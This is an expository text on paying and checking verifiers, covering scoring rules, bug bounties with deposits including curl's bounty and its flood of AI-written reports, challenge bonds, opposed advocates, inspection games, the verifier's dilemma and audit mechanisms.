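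Suppose a miss does only three times as much harm as a false alarm. The principal would like a threshold of 25%, at which the checker with graded evidence produces 71 hits and 52 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as 1, the total harm is 139. To get this threshold, the principal would pay 1 for a hit and 1/3 for a correct pass. But the checker would then gain only 0.054 from looking, so if looking costs it 0.06, it would pass everything unread, and the harm would be 300. Balanced pay would make it look, but with a threshold of 10%, the harm would be about 172. A better compromise is to pay 4.4 times as much for a hit as for a correct pass. The gain is then 0.06, which just covers the cost of looking, the threshold is between 18% and 19%, and the harm is about 143.

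No such compromise is available to a principal for whom a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If payments follow that ratio, a checker gains only 0.003 by looking, so hardly any would look. Balanced pay would persuade a checker to look, but it would still miss 14 faults and raise 130 false alarms, for a total harm of more than 1,500. Flagging all 1,000 items unread would do less harm, at 900. Using the checker's evidence to flag every item with more than a 1% chance of a fault would reduce the harm to about 600, but a principal who receives only verdicts doesn't have that evidence.

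### Asking for a probability instead

The principal can separate estimating the probability of a fault from deciding the verdict. It asks the checker for the probability, pays for it with a proper scoring rule, and then applies its own threshold. The checker's pay depends only on its report and on whether the item is faulty, not on what the principal does with the report, so the checker has no reason to argue for either verdict.

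The quadratic rule is a large improvement for the principal with very costly misses. It raises the checker's gain from looking from 0.003 to 0.041, and the principal can use the checker's honest probability to flag items at 1%. But if looking costs $7, the largest payment has to be about $170, and the average payment is over $160 per item, compared with $17 under balanced pay. The principal also has to pay the 91% of the maximum that a checker would earn by always reporting the base rate.

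The V-shaped rule is much cheaper but elicits less information, because it pays the same for every report on one side of the base rate. A checker that believes an item has a 1% chance of being faulty therefore loses nothing by reporting 9%. Li and colleagues point out that adding a tiny amount of a rule such as the quadratic makes the checker's true belief the only best report and barely weakens the incentive to look. With a mixture of 95% V-shaped and 5% quadratic, the gain from looking is still about 0.07.

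This removes the conflict in theory, but in practice the reward for precision becomes tiny along with the quadratic part. Under the 95/5 mixture, a checker that reports 9% when it believes 1% gives up about 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the gain from looking. A checker that found fine distinctions below the base rate tedious would probably not make them, yet the principal with a 1% threshold depends on them. A larger quadratic share would reward precision more, but it would weaken the incentive to look and increase the total payment. Asking for probabilities therefore makes the conflict less severe, but the principal still has to decide how much to spend on effort and how much on precision.

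Also, to apply any of these rules, the principal must eventually learn the truth about passed items as well as flagged ones. Otherwise, the principal needs the methods in "Scoring verdicts when the truth is not available".

### Unknown evidence and repeated looks

The V-shaped rule rewards a look only if it could change the verdict. Suppose a first look has raised the checker's belief to 47%, and a second would move it to 30% or 64% with equal probability. Under balanced pay, the checker would flag the item in both cases, so the second look adds nothing to expected pay. Under the quadratic rule, it adds about 0.029.

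This helps to explain the results of *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021), which considers a principal who may not know how good the checker's evidence will be and chooses the rule with the largest gain in the worst case. If the principal knows the quality of the evidence exactly, the V-shaped rule is still best. If the principal knows only that the evidence is one of a limited number of kinds, the best curve may have several straight pieces with kinks between them, and a computer can find it efficiently.

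Smooth curves work better when the checker can keep collecting evidence indefinitely. Chen and Yu show that the quadratic rule is the best smooth rule for a general model of many small pieces of evidence. For a checker that estimates a probability from repeated yes/no observations, such as tosses of a biased coin, the best smooth rule is logarithmic, which bases payment on the logarithm of the probability the checker gave to the actual outcome.

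Their results limit only the average payment, and the logarithmic rule can impose very large fines. If the largest reward is 1, a checker that reported a 1% chance of a fault in a faulty item would owe 5.6. Limited liability would protect a checker from paying that much, so the quadratic rule is more practical for a principal who is unsure of the evidence. However, Li and colleagues show that where the best rule offers a gain of c, the quadratic rule may offer as little as c², so a gain of 0.07 could fall to 0.005.

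Checking in stages creates another difficulty, because finding nothing is also evidence. If an hour's search finds half of all faults and never raises a false alarm, an hour without a finding lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 5.3%. Li and Libgober model a checker that decides after each period whether to continue, and in their model the best kink for the next period changes with the checker's belief. A rule designed for the start of the search may therefore let the checker stop too early, and one designed for the end may give it no reason to begin.

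They find that a single report at the end can induce as much effort as any more complicated scheme in three cases: when a search without findings leaves the belief unchanged, when any finding settles the question, and when only one kind of finding is possible. Otherwise, the principal may get more work by letting the checker report at any time and reducing the rewards over time. In one ten-period example, this scheme sustained effort at costs of up to 0.049 per period, compared with 0.041 for a single final report. If rewards increased over time instead, a checker could conceal an early finding and claim a larger reward later.

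### Cautious checkers

Everything so far assumes that the checker cares only about its average pay. In the earlier example from Liu and Saona, an analyst who honestly reports a 75% chance of success gets only 43.75 if the project fails. A sufficiently cautious analyst would therefore rather report 50% and get 75 whether or not the project succeeds.

Milder risk aversion also pulls reports towards 50%. For example, a checker might value an even chance of earning 1 or nothing the same as a certain 0.38. In the form of risk aversion that Liu and Saona use, it would report 17.5% for an item it believed had a 10% chance of being faulty. A principal that meant to flag only items above 15% would then flag any that the checker believed were above about 8%.

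If the principal knows how cautious the checker is, it can adjust the payments to restore honesty. Liu and Saona prove that the best rule for inducing effort still has its kink at the base rate, but the level of the payments now matters as well as the gaps between them. For the cautious checker in the running example, their formula gives 1 for any correct verdict, 0.83 for a false alarm and nothing for a miss. With the yes/no signal, looking is worth about 0.108 to this checker under these payments, compared with 0.046 under balanced pay.

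The difference comes from what the checker stands to lose. Under balanced pay, the checker usually earns little, and looking improves its chance of a rare bonus, which a cautious checker values at less than the bonus's average payout. Under the other rule, it usually earns nearly the maximum, and looking protects it against the rare miss that would leave it with nothing. This rule is expensive for the principal because it raises the average payment from 0.17 to 0.96 per item.

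A principal often doesn't know how cautious the checker is, which leaves it far fewer options. Liu and Saona consider which payment rules keep checkers honest at every degree of caution. Apart from special payments for reports of complete certainty, these rules either ignore the report or pay a fixed amount if the checker is right about whether a fault is more likely than not, and a smaller fixed amount if it is wrong. The second kind is accuracy pay, which gives a checker with the yes/no signal no reason to look.

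The checker can instead be paid in chances of winning a fixed sum, with its score setting the probability. Only two outcomes are then possible, so a checker that wants the prize does best by maximising its chance of winning, however averse to risk it is. Balanced pay would award the prize for every hit and a one-in-nine chance of it for every correct pass.

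## Paying for faults found: bounties, deposits and opposed checkers

Scoring rules require the principal to learn the truth about passed items as well as flagged ones. A bounty pays a checker only for reported faults that the principal confirms, so the principal has to investigate only the reports. Software projects offer bounties to outsiders who find security flaws, and some scientists have tried them for errors in published papers.

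The weakness of a bounty is that a false alarm costs the checker very little. Suppose a confirmed report earns a reward R and each submission costs the checker c in time and effort. The checker may also have to put down a deposit D, which it gets back only if the report is valid. If it puts the probability of a fault at p, it expects to earn pR − (1 − p)D − c by reporting and nothing by staying silent. Reporting pays when

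p > (c + D) / (R + D).

This is the earlier threshold formula, with F = c + D and M = R − c. For a $500 reward and a $5 submission cost, the threshold is 1% with no deposit, 10% with a $50 deposit and about 50% with a $500 deposit.

The table shows how the checker with graded evidence would treat the 1,000 items if there were no limit on how many it could report. The last column compares its earnings with those of the better of two lazy strategies, reporting everything or reporting nothing.

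| Deposit | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Share of reports that are valid | Gain from looking, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99 | 475 | 17% | $1.40 |
| $50 | 10% | 86 | 130 | 40% | $35 |
| $500 | About 50% | 51 | 16 | 76% | $17 |

With no deposit, a checker could report all 1,000 items as faulty without reading them and make $45,000 after submission costs, so it has little reason to read them. A $50 deposit on each report cuts that profit to zero, the same as for reporting nothing. This is another form of balanced pay, because the threshold again equals the base rate. The deposit gives the checker a reason to read the items and also discourages doubtful reports.

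A deposit matters more when reports cost less to write. If software cut the submission cost from $5 to 5 cents, the threshold would drop from 1% to 0.01% without a deposit, but only from 10% to 9.1% with a $50 deposit.

### The end of curl's bounty

The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over networks, ran a bug bounty without deposits from April 2019 to January 2026. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, published the results in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts. In the bounty's first five and a half years, the project received 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. Rewards ranged from about $500 for a low-severity flaw to almost $5,000 for a high-severity one, and averaged $1,220.

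In 2025 the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By July, about a fifth of submissions were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", worthless reports written with language models, and the other reports had got worse too. At a 5% success rate and the same average reward, a report would still have earned its sender about $60 on average. Three or four members of curl's security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report.

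The penalties for bad reports were weak. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation for an invalid report, but Stenberg points out that a newcomer can open another account. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported that Stenberg also tried banning people and asking them to declare their use of AI. Banned users could return under new names, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting to AI use. Limited liability is extreme here, because a sender who can discard an account has almost nothing to lose.

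The project then stopped paying, but reports kept coming. In March, Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* (2026) that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. By April, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Money was evidently not the only reward. Researchers may also value public credit, so R should include it.

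In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the better reports mainly to better AI tools. Maintainers of many other projects had noticed the improvement too, so the end of the bounty should not get the credit. Money also cannot fully explain the earlier flood of reports, because HackerOne's figures showed that the number of reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year.

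More accurate reports didn't mean less work for curl. Out of every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 did not describe a vulnerability. With twice as many reports and a success rate of 15.5%, the corresponding number would be about 169, although more of those now identified some other bug. The real vulnerabilities also needed work. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that people should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, partly in the hope that others would help assess them.

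Rewards that rise with severity also tempt reporters to exaggerate how serious a flaw is, for example when a high-severity flaw pays ten times as much as a low-severity one. Stenberg says in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. He wrote this months after the bounty ended, so money cannot be the only reason researchers exaggerate.

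### Deposits, fees and proof

Some platforms charge deposits. Code4rena and Cantina run bounties for blockchain software, where reporters can pay in digital tokens. Under Code4rena's *Bounties* rules, each report requires a deposit of 25 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. Reporters get it back if the finding is valid or the owner accepts it but decides not to fix it. With a reward of $500 and a submission cost of $5, this deposit sets the threshold at 5.7%. With a reward of $5,000, the threshold is only 0.6%, and raising it to 10% would take a deposit of $550. A deposit that rose with the claimed severity would keep the threshold steady and make it more expensive to exaggerate severity.

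Cantina's *Deposits for bounty submissions* describes a different rule, which returns the deposit to reporters who make honest mistakes but not to those who submit spam, low-effort or AI-generated work, or who greatly exaggerate the severity of a fault. This penalises carelessness more than reporting while unsure. But the platform must distinguish honest mistakes from careless ones, which means judging effort it cannot observe.

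Ethereum, a blockchain network, charges a nonrefundable fee, which raises c in the formula instead of D. A $45 fee would set the same 10% threshold as a $50 deposit. But reporters with valid findings would also pay the fee, so the gain from looking in the running example would fall from $35 to $32 per item.

Any charge may keep out people who have found real faults. Stenberg gives this as one reason for not charging at curl, along with the work of handling international payments and refunds. The deposit formula assumes that a dollar lost matters as much as a dollar gained. For a reporter who has $600 and values each doubling of wealth equally, the threshold with a $50 deposit is about 14% instead of 10%. With a $500 deposit it is 75% instead of 50%, and somebody with less than $500 could not report at all.

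The judge's mistakes also deter valid reports. If the judge wrongly rejects a tenth of valid findings, the threshold for reporting with a $500 deposit rises from about 50% to 56%. If the judge rejects half of them, even a reporter who is certain of the fault expects to lose $5 by reporting it. The risk of wrongful rejection is greater when the judge also pays the reward, because each rejection saves the judge money. curl's bounty had the opposite incentive for much of its life. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the researchers and gave curl an extra 20% for each award, so the project gained money when it confirmed a flaw.

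Another approach is to demand evidence that is easy to produce only if the fault is real. Ethereum requires a working demonstration of the flaw, and GitHub's *Raising the bar* urges researchers to prepare one before they submit. This discourages false alarms without taking money from anyone, and it gives the judge something to run. But a person may spot a real flaw without being able to exploit it. The approach is also less useful for faults that nobody can demonstrate mechanically, such as a weak argument in a manuscript.

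### Rewards for enforcing the law

So far the reporter has been unsure whether there is a fault, but a reporter can also knowingly send a false report. The deposit formula still applies if p is the probability that the principal will accept the report.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, study this problem for police officers and inspectors. A corrupt enforcer can ignore an offence in return for a bribe, frame an innocent person, or extort money by threatening to frame someone. Bribery leads to a miss, framing is a deliberate false alarm, and extortion ends in a correct pass that the innocent person has to pay for. All three weaken deterrence. If offenders pay $1,000 on average and innocent people pay $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it.

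In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler considered reducing bribery by rewarding enforcers for reporting offences or by making them post bonds. A reward discourages bribery because an enforcer who takes a bribe forgoes the reward. Polinsky and Shavell show that the same reward makes framing innocent people more attractive.

Suppose an offence carries a fine of $10,000. The state detects 10% of bribes and 6% of framings, cancels the corrupt gain, and fines each guilty party another $10,000. An offender and an enforcer who agree on a bribe avoid the original fine, but they give up the enforcer's reward and face combined expected fines of $2,000. The reward must be at least $8,000 to prevent bribery. But framing becomes profitable once the reward exceeds $638, the point at which a 94% chance of collecting it balances a 6% chance of the $10,000 fine.

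Any reward between these limits allows both kinds of corruption. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward is always at one of the two limits. In this example it is $638, and offenders still pay bribes of about $7,500. In a second example, where enforcers have fewer opportunities to frame people and less bargaining power over bribes, the best reward is $9,600, which eliminates bribery but not extortion.

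In Polinsky and Shavell's model, punishing extortion can do harm, because an enforcer who would profit from framing somebody may do so if extortion becomes too risky. They acknowledge that this could change if framing took effort to set up, since punishing extortion would then make that effort less worthwhile.

They also warn that rewarded enforcers may pursue the same offenders and neglect work that earns no personal credit, such as helping colleagues. Bounties that pay only the first person to report a flaw can cause similar duplication. According to Elektroniktidningen's article, software projects now receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

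### When nobody reports anything

Because effort is hidden, a lack of reports under a bounty does not show that anyone looked. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) models people who decide in turn whether to pay for an investigation. If they are looking for faults, a successful investigation proves that there is one, but an unsuccessful one does not prove that the item is sound. The reward for discovery attracts people who already think a fault is likely. Because each attempt has a cost, people almost surely stop investigating after a finite number of attempts, and they may stop before anyone finds an existing fault.

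As a simplified example, suppose each search costs $20 and, like the hour's search in the last section, finds half of all faults. At a base rate of 10%, the first search is worthwhile only if the bounty exceeds $400. If it fails, a fault is less likely, so the next person needs a bounty of at least $760, and after two failures, $1,480. The bounty has to nearly double after each failure to keep people searching. Stenberg's advice to start with modest rewards and raise them later fits this pattern.

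### Challenge bonds

The money for a reward can also come from whoever made the error. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose such a system for AI agents that do work for one another. An agent submits its result together with a bond. For a fixed period, anyone may dispute the result, and the system may require the challenger to post a bond too. A verifier then decides who is right. If the challenger wins, it receives the agent's bond, and if it loses, it forfeits its own. Others can challenge the ruling in turn, which puts the verifier's bond at risk. (Some other systems settle disputes by a vote among token holders.)

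The deposit formula also gives the challenger's threshold, where R is now the agent's bond, D is the challenger's bond and c is the cost of demonstrating the error.

Shi and Joo conclude that honest work is the only rational choice, provided that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at a reasonable cost. But they use the same symbol for the probability that a result is wrong and the probability that somebody will challenge a wrong result. These can be very different. If 99% of results are correct, few people will find it profitable to look for errors, and a wrong result may well go unchallenged. Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may avoid obscure tasks, and suggest paying some of them to investigate regardless of the expected profit. The principal then has to make sure they actually do so.

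### Two checkers paid for opposite conclusions

Bounties and challenge bonds pay only for evidence against an item. A principal who wants evidence on both sides could ask one neutral checker to look for both, or pay two checkers to argue for opposite conclusions, as a court hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), explain why using two opposed checkers can cost less.

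An editor who may accept a manuscript, reject it or ask for revisions can illustrate their argument. One search is for decisive strengths and another is for a serious fault. Each costs $7 and succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the other. If only one search succeeds, the editor accepts or rejects the manuscript accordingly. If both succeed or both fail, the editor asks for revisions. Pay can depend only on this decision, because the editor cannot write a contract that specifies the evidence.

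An editor must pay a neutral referee when a paper is accepted or rejected, since paying for revisions would reward doing nothing. One search leads to acceptance or rejection 30% of the time, and two searches do 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because, if both succeed, their findings may cancel out. Each search costs the referee $7, so to make the second worthwhile, the editor must pay about $58 for each acceptance or rejection. The average payment is then $24.50, although the two searches cost only $14.

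Suppose one referee earns money only if the editor accepts, and the other only if the editor rejects. Each wins 21% of the time if they search and never otherwise. Paying about $33 per win is enough to get both to search, and the editor spends an average of $14 on the two of them. If each search succeeded half the time, the two advocates would still search, but the neutral referee would never make the second search, whatever the payment, because a second search would not increase the chance of being paid.

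This advantage disappears if the editor can pay directly for evidence. A neutral referee paid $23.33 for each useful finding would make both searches, at the same average cost of $14.

The comparison also assumes that nobody hides evidence. An advocate for acceptance who found a serious fault would want to conceal it, and the opponent would find it only 30% of the time. The neutral referee is also tempted to hide evidence, because reporting findings on both sides leads to revisions and no pay. If the advocates differ in ability, the editor may mistake a poor search for a lack of evidence.

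Finally, the two advocates could collude by taking turns, so that only one of them searched each manuscript. They would earn an average of $10 per manuscript between them and spend $7, leaving $3 to share. The editor would then see evidence on only one side.

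## When those being checked respond: inspection games and the verifier's dilemma

The running example assumes that 100 of the 1,000 items are faulty however the checker behaves, which suits accidental faults. But a firm that pollutes a river or hides income chooses to do so after weighing the risk of inspection, so the base rate depends on the checking. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that this is not a standard statistical problem, because guilt is an opponent's choice rather than a state of nature.

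Game theorists study such cases as inspection games, in which an inspector (the checker) faces somebody who may break a rule. Suppose each of the 1,000 items comes from a different firm. A firm that breaks the rule gains 20 if nobody inspects it and loses 80 if the inspector catches it. Each inspection costs the inspector 5 and reveals any violation, and the inspector earns 50 for each violation caught.

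| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −5, firm 0 | Inspector 45, firm −80 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, firm 0 | Inspector 0, firm 20 |

No pair of fixed choices by the inspector and the firms is stable. If every firm complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, and firms would start to violate. Once they all did, the inspector would inspect them all, and they would go back to complying. Both sides are unpredictable in the only equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own behaviour.

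The inspection rate x must make firms indifferent between complying and violating, so 20(1 − x) = 80x and x is 20%. The violation rate y must make the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so 50y = 5 and y is 10%. The inspector therefore inspects 200 of the 1,000 firms and catches about 20 of the 100 violators. The general game analyzed in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) likewise has a single equilibrium, in which some violation and some inspection always remain.

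### What rewards and fines change

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 20% | 10% |
| Reward raised from 50 to 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Fine raised from 80 to 180 | 10% | 10% |

The formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) show that each side's equilibrium rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. Doubling the inspector's reward halves the firms' violation rate and doesn't change the inspection rate. The fine affects only the inspection rate, which halves when the fine is more than doubled.

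When the reward goes up, the inspector wants to inspect everyone as long as 10% of firms violate. Violating then stops being worthwhile, so firms violate less until inspecting is no more attractive than before. When the fine goes up, firms stop violating, the inspector finds nothing and cuts back, and the lower inspection rate tempts some firms to violate again. The larger fine still saves the cost of 100 inspections, and it would also deter violations if something kept the inspector from cutting back.

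### Announcing the inspection rate

An inspector can get much better results by promising an inspection rate in advance and keeping the promise. Suppose the principal carries out the inspections itself. It earns no reward for catching a violation, but an inspection prevents the 50 of harm that the violation would otherwise cause it. Without such a promise, the principal still inspects 20% of firms in equilibrium, and 10% of firms still commit violations. The principal spends 1,000 on 200 inspections and suffers 4,000 of harm from the 80 violations it misses, an average loss of 5 per firm.

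Now suppose it commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of firms, chosen at random. Violating is no longer profitable, so every firm complies, and the principal loses only the cost of the inspections, about 1 per firm. The firms are no worse off, because those that violated were gaining nothing on average. Announcing the rate doesn't help violators as long as firms can't predict which of them the inspector will visit.

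The promise to inspect has to be credible, because once all firms comply, the principal would save money by not inspecting. *Recursive Inspection Games* suggests a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds the firms can verify. The inspector must also prefer compliance to catching violators. The original inspector, who earned 50 per catch and suffered no harm from violations, would do worse if its announcement deterred everyone. A principal that pays an inspector only for catches therefore gives it no reason to deter violations.

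Commitment protects less when inspections can run out. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and a firm that sees every inspection wants to violate once. With the same gain and fine, the inspector should commit to a one-in-six chance of inspecting in the first period. The firm will then comply in the first period, but if the inspection is used then, the firm will violate safely in the second.

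### When inspections can be wrong

Real inspections produce false alarms and misses. The standard example is nuclear material accounting, which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that countries do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) describes the calculation. The inspector takes the material present at the start of a period, adds what came in, and subtracts what went out and what remains at the end. The result is called "material unaccounted for".

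Because of measurement errors, this difference is rarely zero, even at an honest plant, so the inspector raises an alarm only if it exceeds a cut-off. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg and a diversion is useful only if it reaches 4.25 kg. The two bell curves are then 4.25/2, or about 2.12, standard deviations apart, which is the d′ of the checker in the running example.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. In the version that Avenhaus and Zamir solve, the problem splits into two games.

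The first game takes the false-alarm rate as given. The inspector chooses the test that catches the most diversions, while the plant's operator chooses the way of diverting that the test is least likely to catch. Their interests are directly opposed in this game, whatever each stands to gain or lose overall, because an operator that has decided to divert wants to avoid detection. The solution gives the lowest miss rate the inspector can guarantee for each false-alarm rate.

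When there are several accounting periods and early detection does not matter, the best test adds up the missing material over all of them. If the inspector overestimates the stock at the end of January, January's balance shows too little missing and February's too much, and the two errors cancel in the total. If measurements are equally accurate in both periods, the operator does best by taking half the material in each.

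The second game determines the false-alarm rate and the probability of a violation. The two sides' interests partly coincide here, since both want to avoid false alarms (*Inspector Leadership*, 2009). Separating the two games is useful in practice because the first needs only technical facts about measurement. In the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), Akira Okada explains that the question of deterrence also involves "political parameters", meaning what each side gains and loses.

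To apply this to the example, suppose a false alarm costs an honest operator 10. The operator is indifferent between complying and violating when

20 × miss rate − 80 × (1 − miss rate) = −10 × false-alarm rate.

The table shows the solution for this fine and for a fine of only 5, assuming that the inspector tests every operator at no cost and considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

| Fine | Alarm if missing material exceeds | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Violation rate |
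|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.9 kg | 0.15% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2.1 kg | 15% | 14% | 10% |

With the large fine, a test that misses 80% of violations is enough to deter them, because a 20% chance of losing 80 cancels out an 80% chance of gaining 20. The inspector can therefore set a very high cut-off and accuse almost no honest operators. With the small fine, the inspector needs a much more sensitive test to deter violations, and that test also accuses about one honest operator in seven.

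Unlike in the simple game, the larger fine also reduces violations. The inspector still flags when the probability of a violation exceeds 10%, but with a higher cut-off, an alarm is much stronger evidence of guilt, so it can raise the probability above 10% even if hardly anyone commits a violation. This effect is absent from the simple game because the inspector there can only choose whether to inspect.

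Commitment helps here too. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyses an inspector that announces its test beforehand. The same equation sets the false-alarm rate, but the operator now complies. If all 1,000 operators comply, the inspector will still raise one or two false alarms with the large fine and about 150 with the small one. Its precision is zero because every alarm is false, even though the test achieves what the principal wants. A principal that judged the inspector by its precision or number of catches would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

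### When early detection matters

A test that adds up the whole year's missing material works poorly if the principal needs to detect a diversion by March. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a game in which early detection is valuable and the operator can abandon a diversion halfway if the first balance looks suspicious. They solved the game numerically because its equations were too complex to solve exactly.

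Rothenstein and Zamir solve a simpler case. A plant can start polluting at any time before a perfect check at the end of the year, and the inspector can make one surprise visit before then. If the visit always gives the right answer, the inspector should choose a random date in the first 7.6 months, and the pollution will go undetected for an average of 4.4 months. With the error rates of the running example, 10% false alarms and 20% misses, the average rises to about 5.5 months. It rises partly because the visit can miss pollution, and partly because after a false alarm the operator knows that the inspector has used its only visit and starts polluting at once.

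### The verifier's dilemma

Successful deterrence creates a problem for a principal that pays somebody else to do the checking. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, encountered it while designing a system in which strangers train AI models for payment and other strangers, called verifiers, check the work by repeating parts of the training. They prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", and checking costs anything at all, no payment rule has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which everyone is honest. (In a pure-strategy equilibrium, nobody chooses at random.)

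Suppose there were such an equilibrium. The trainers would all do honest work, and an honest check of honest work always gives "success". A verifier that reported "success" without checking would therefore receive the same payment and save the cost of the check. Since the verifier would do better by not checking, this cannot be an equilibrium.

No reward for catches or fine for misses can change this, because with no faults there is nothing to catch or miss. The proof assumes that honest checks never raise false alarms. Dropping that assumption would still not give a lone verifier a reason to check, since it could imitate an honest checker by flagging the same share of items at random.

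A little cheating does not help much either. Zhao and colleagues show that if an undetected fault is rare enough, a verifier in their basic system does best to skip the check. This happens when

share of dishonest work < cost of a check / extra reward for a catch.

With a cost of 5 and an extra reward of 50, the limit is 10%, the same as the violation rate in the simple inspection game. If one piece of work in a thousand were dishonest, the extra reward would have to exceed 5,000, and if one in a million were, 5 million. Any cap on rewards therefore leaves some rate of cheating that is too low to keep verifiers working. In experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that verifiers could gain by checking less than they should even when a substantial share of trainers cheated.

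The theorem allows equilibria in which some people cheat and some verifiers check, as in the simple inspection game. It is also consistent with the case for commitment, since a principal that inspects in person can bind itself to do the work, and one that can watch its inspectors can pay them for each visit. The dilemma arises when the principal promises careful checks but cannot see whether the checker makes them. Zhao and colleagues avoid it by planting known deviations for verifiers to find, the approach discussed in "Testing the checker with planted items and repeat checks".

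### Auditing the claims that gain most from lying

So far the inspector has treated all firms alike. If the people being checked must first make a claim, the principal can check mainly the claims that would benefit a liar most. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised retest. The teacher wants each grade to match the student's true competence and as few retests as possible. Reporting honestly must be every student's best choice whatever the others do, and the teacher may never give an honest student less than their true score.

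Their mechanism has a cut-off, γ. Any student who reports γ or less gets γ without a retest. A student who reports a higher score t gets that grade, but faces a retest with probability

(t − γ) / (t + ξ),

where −ξ is the grade for a student caught lying. If γ is 0.5 and the lowest possible grade is zero, a student who reports 0.9 has a 44% chance of a retest. A liar who makes that report has a 56% chance of getting 0.9 and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 0.5. The student could have had 0.5 without lying. If the teacher could give a grade of −1, a 21% chance of a retest would be enough.

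Meir and colleagues prove that, when retests are perfectly accurate, no mechanism meeting these requirements does better. If the most a liar can expect from such a mechanism is γ, honest students must get at least γ too, or they would lie, so the teacher has to overgrade everyone whose true score is lower. The teacher must also audit reports of t at least as often as the formula requires, or a false report of t would be worth more than γ. A lower cut-off therefore means more accurate grades but more audits.

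In an example based on US income-tax brackets, auditing 30% of taxpayers and taking the whole income of anyone caught lying would allow everyone to pay the correct rate. If the government capped the top rate at 25%, it would need to audit only 14.6%, and taxpayers would keep an extra 0.3% of their income on average. For scores distributed like those on the SAT, a US college admissions test, retesting 20% of students would keep average overgrading below 5%.

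Noisy retests make the task much harder, because an honest student may have a bad day, so a lower score does not prove that the student lied. For this case, Meir and colleagues use a proper scoring rule. In their simplest version, a student who reports r is retested with probability r. The grade is r + 1/4 without a retest and twice the retest score minus 3/4 with one. A student whose true average is t can expect a grade of 1/4 + 2rt − r², which is highest when r = t.

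That robustness requires many more retests. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher must retest half the students and will overgrade them by an average of 0.083. With perfectly accurate retests, the cut-off mechanism would achieve the same average overgrading with the same maximum penalty by retesting only about 11%. Meir and colleagues have not shown that their noisy mechanisms are the best possible, so some of this difference may be avoidable.

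Both versions require the teacher to commit to the retests. When everyone is honest, every accurate retest confirms the report, so the teacher would be tempted to skip the retests if nobody would notice. If the teacher delegated them to an assistant whose work nobody sees, the verifier's dilemma would return.

### Tests that impostors sometimes pass

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study a principal who can check claims only with pass–fail tests. For example, a seller might test someone who claims to be a student by requesting a document or asking questions. The probability of passing depends on who the person really is, but anyone can fail on purpose by withholding a document or leaving a question blank.

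People can fail a test on purpose, which limits how a principal can use the results. Suppose skilled people pass whenever they try and unskilled people always fail. The principal can reserve a benefit for the skilled by giving it to those who pass, but it cannot reserve one for the unskilled by giving it to those who fail, because skilled people who wanted it would fail deliberately.

Ball and Kattwinkel also ask which test the principal should use for each claim. The choice is easy if there is one test that honest claimants are most likely to pass and everyone else is least likely to pass. Their definition of a best test is somewhat broader than this, and if every claim has one, the principal needs only that test for each claim. If a claim has no best test, the principal may need to choose among several at random, because different tests deter different impostors.

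In a simple version of their main application, students value a product at 60 and other customers value it at 100. Students always pass the seller's check, and others who pose as students pass with probability α. A customer who fails gets no product and pays nothing. If students pay 60, another customer can expect to gain 40α by posing as a student, so the seller can charge other customers at most 100 − 40α. That is 60 if the check stops no impostors, 88 if it lets through 30% of them, and 100 if it stops them all. Even a weak check therefore lets the seller charge other customers more than 60, and each small improvement raises that limit slightly.

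A fine for failing would make up for a weak check. If 30% of impostors pass, a fine of just over 17 would let the seller charge other customers the full 100. But Ball and Kattwinkel assume that customers can walk away without paying, which rules out such fines. In practice, some genuine students would also fail the check, and the fine would punish them for the seller's false alarms.

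## Testing the checker with planted items and repeat checks

A principal that cannot watch the checker can still measure the checker's accuracy on a small share of the items. The principal can plant items whose status it already knows, or have someone else repeat the check on a random sample. If the checker can't tell which items are tests, it has to treat every item as a possible test.

Suppose examining an item costs the checker 5, and the principal plants faulty items and fines the checker for each one it passes. Examining everything is at least as good for the checker as passing everything unread if

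share of items planted × rise in detection from effort × fine ≥ cost of effort per item.

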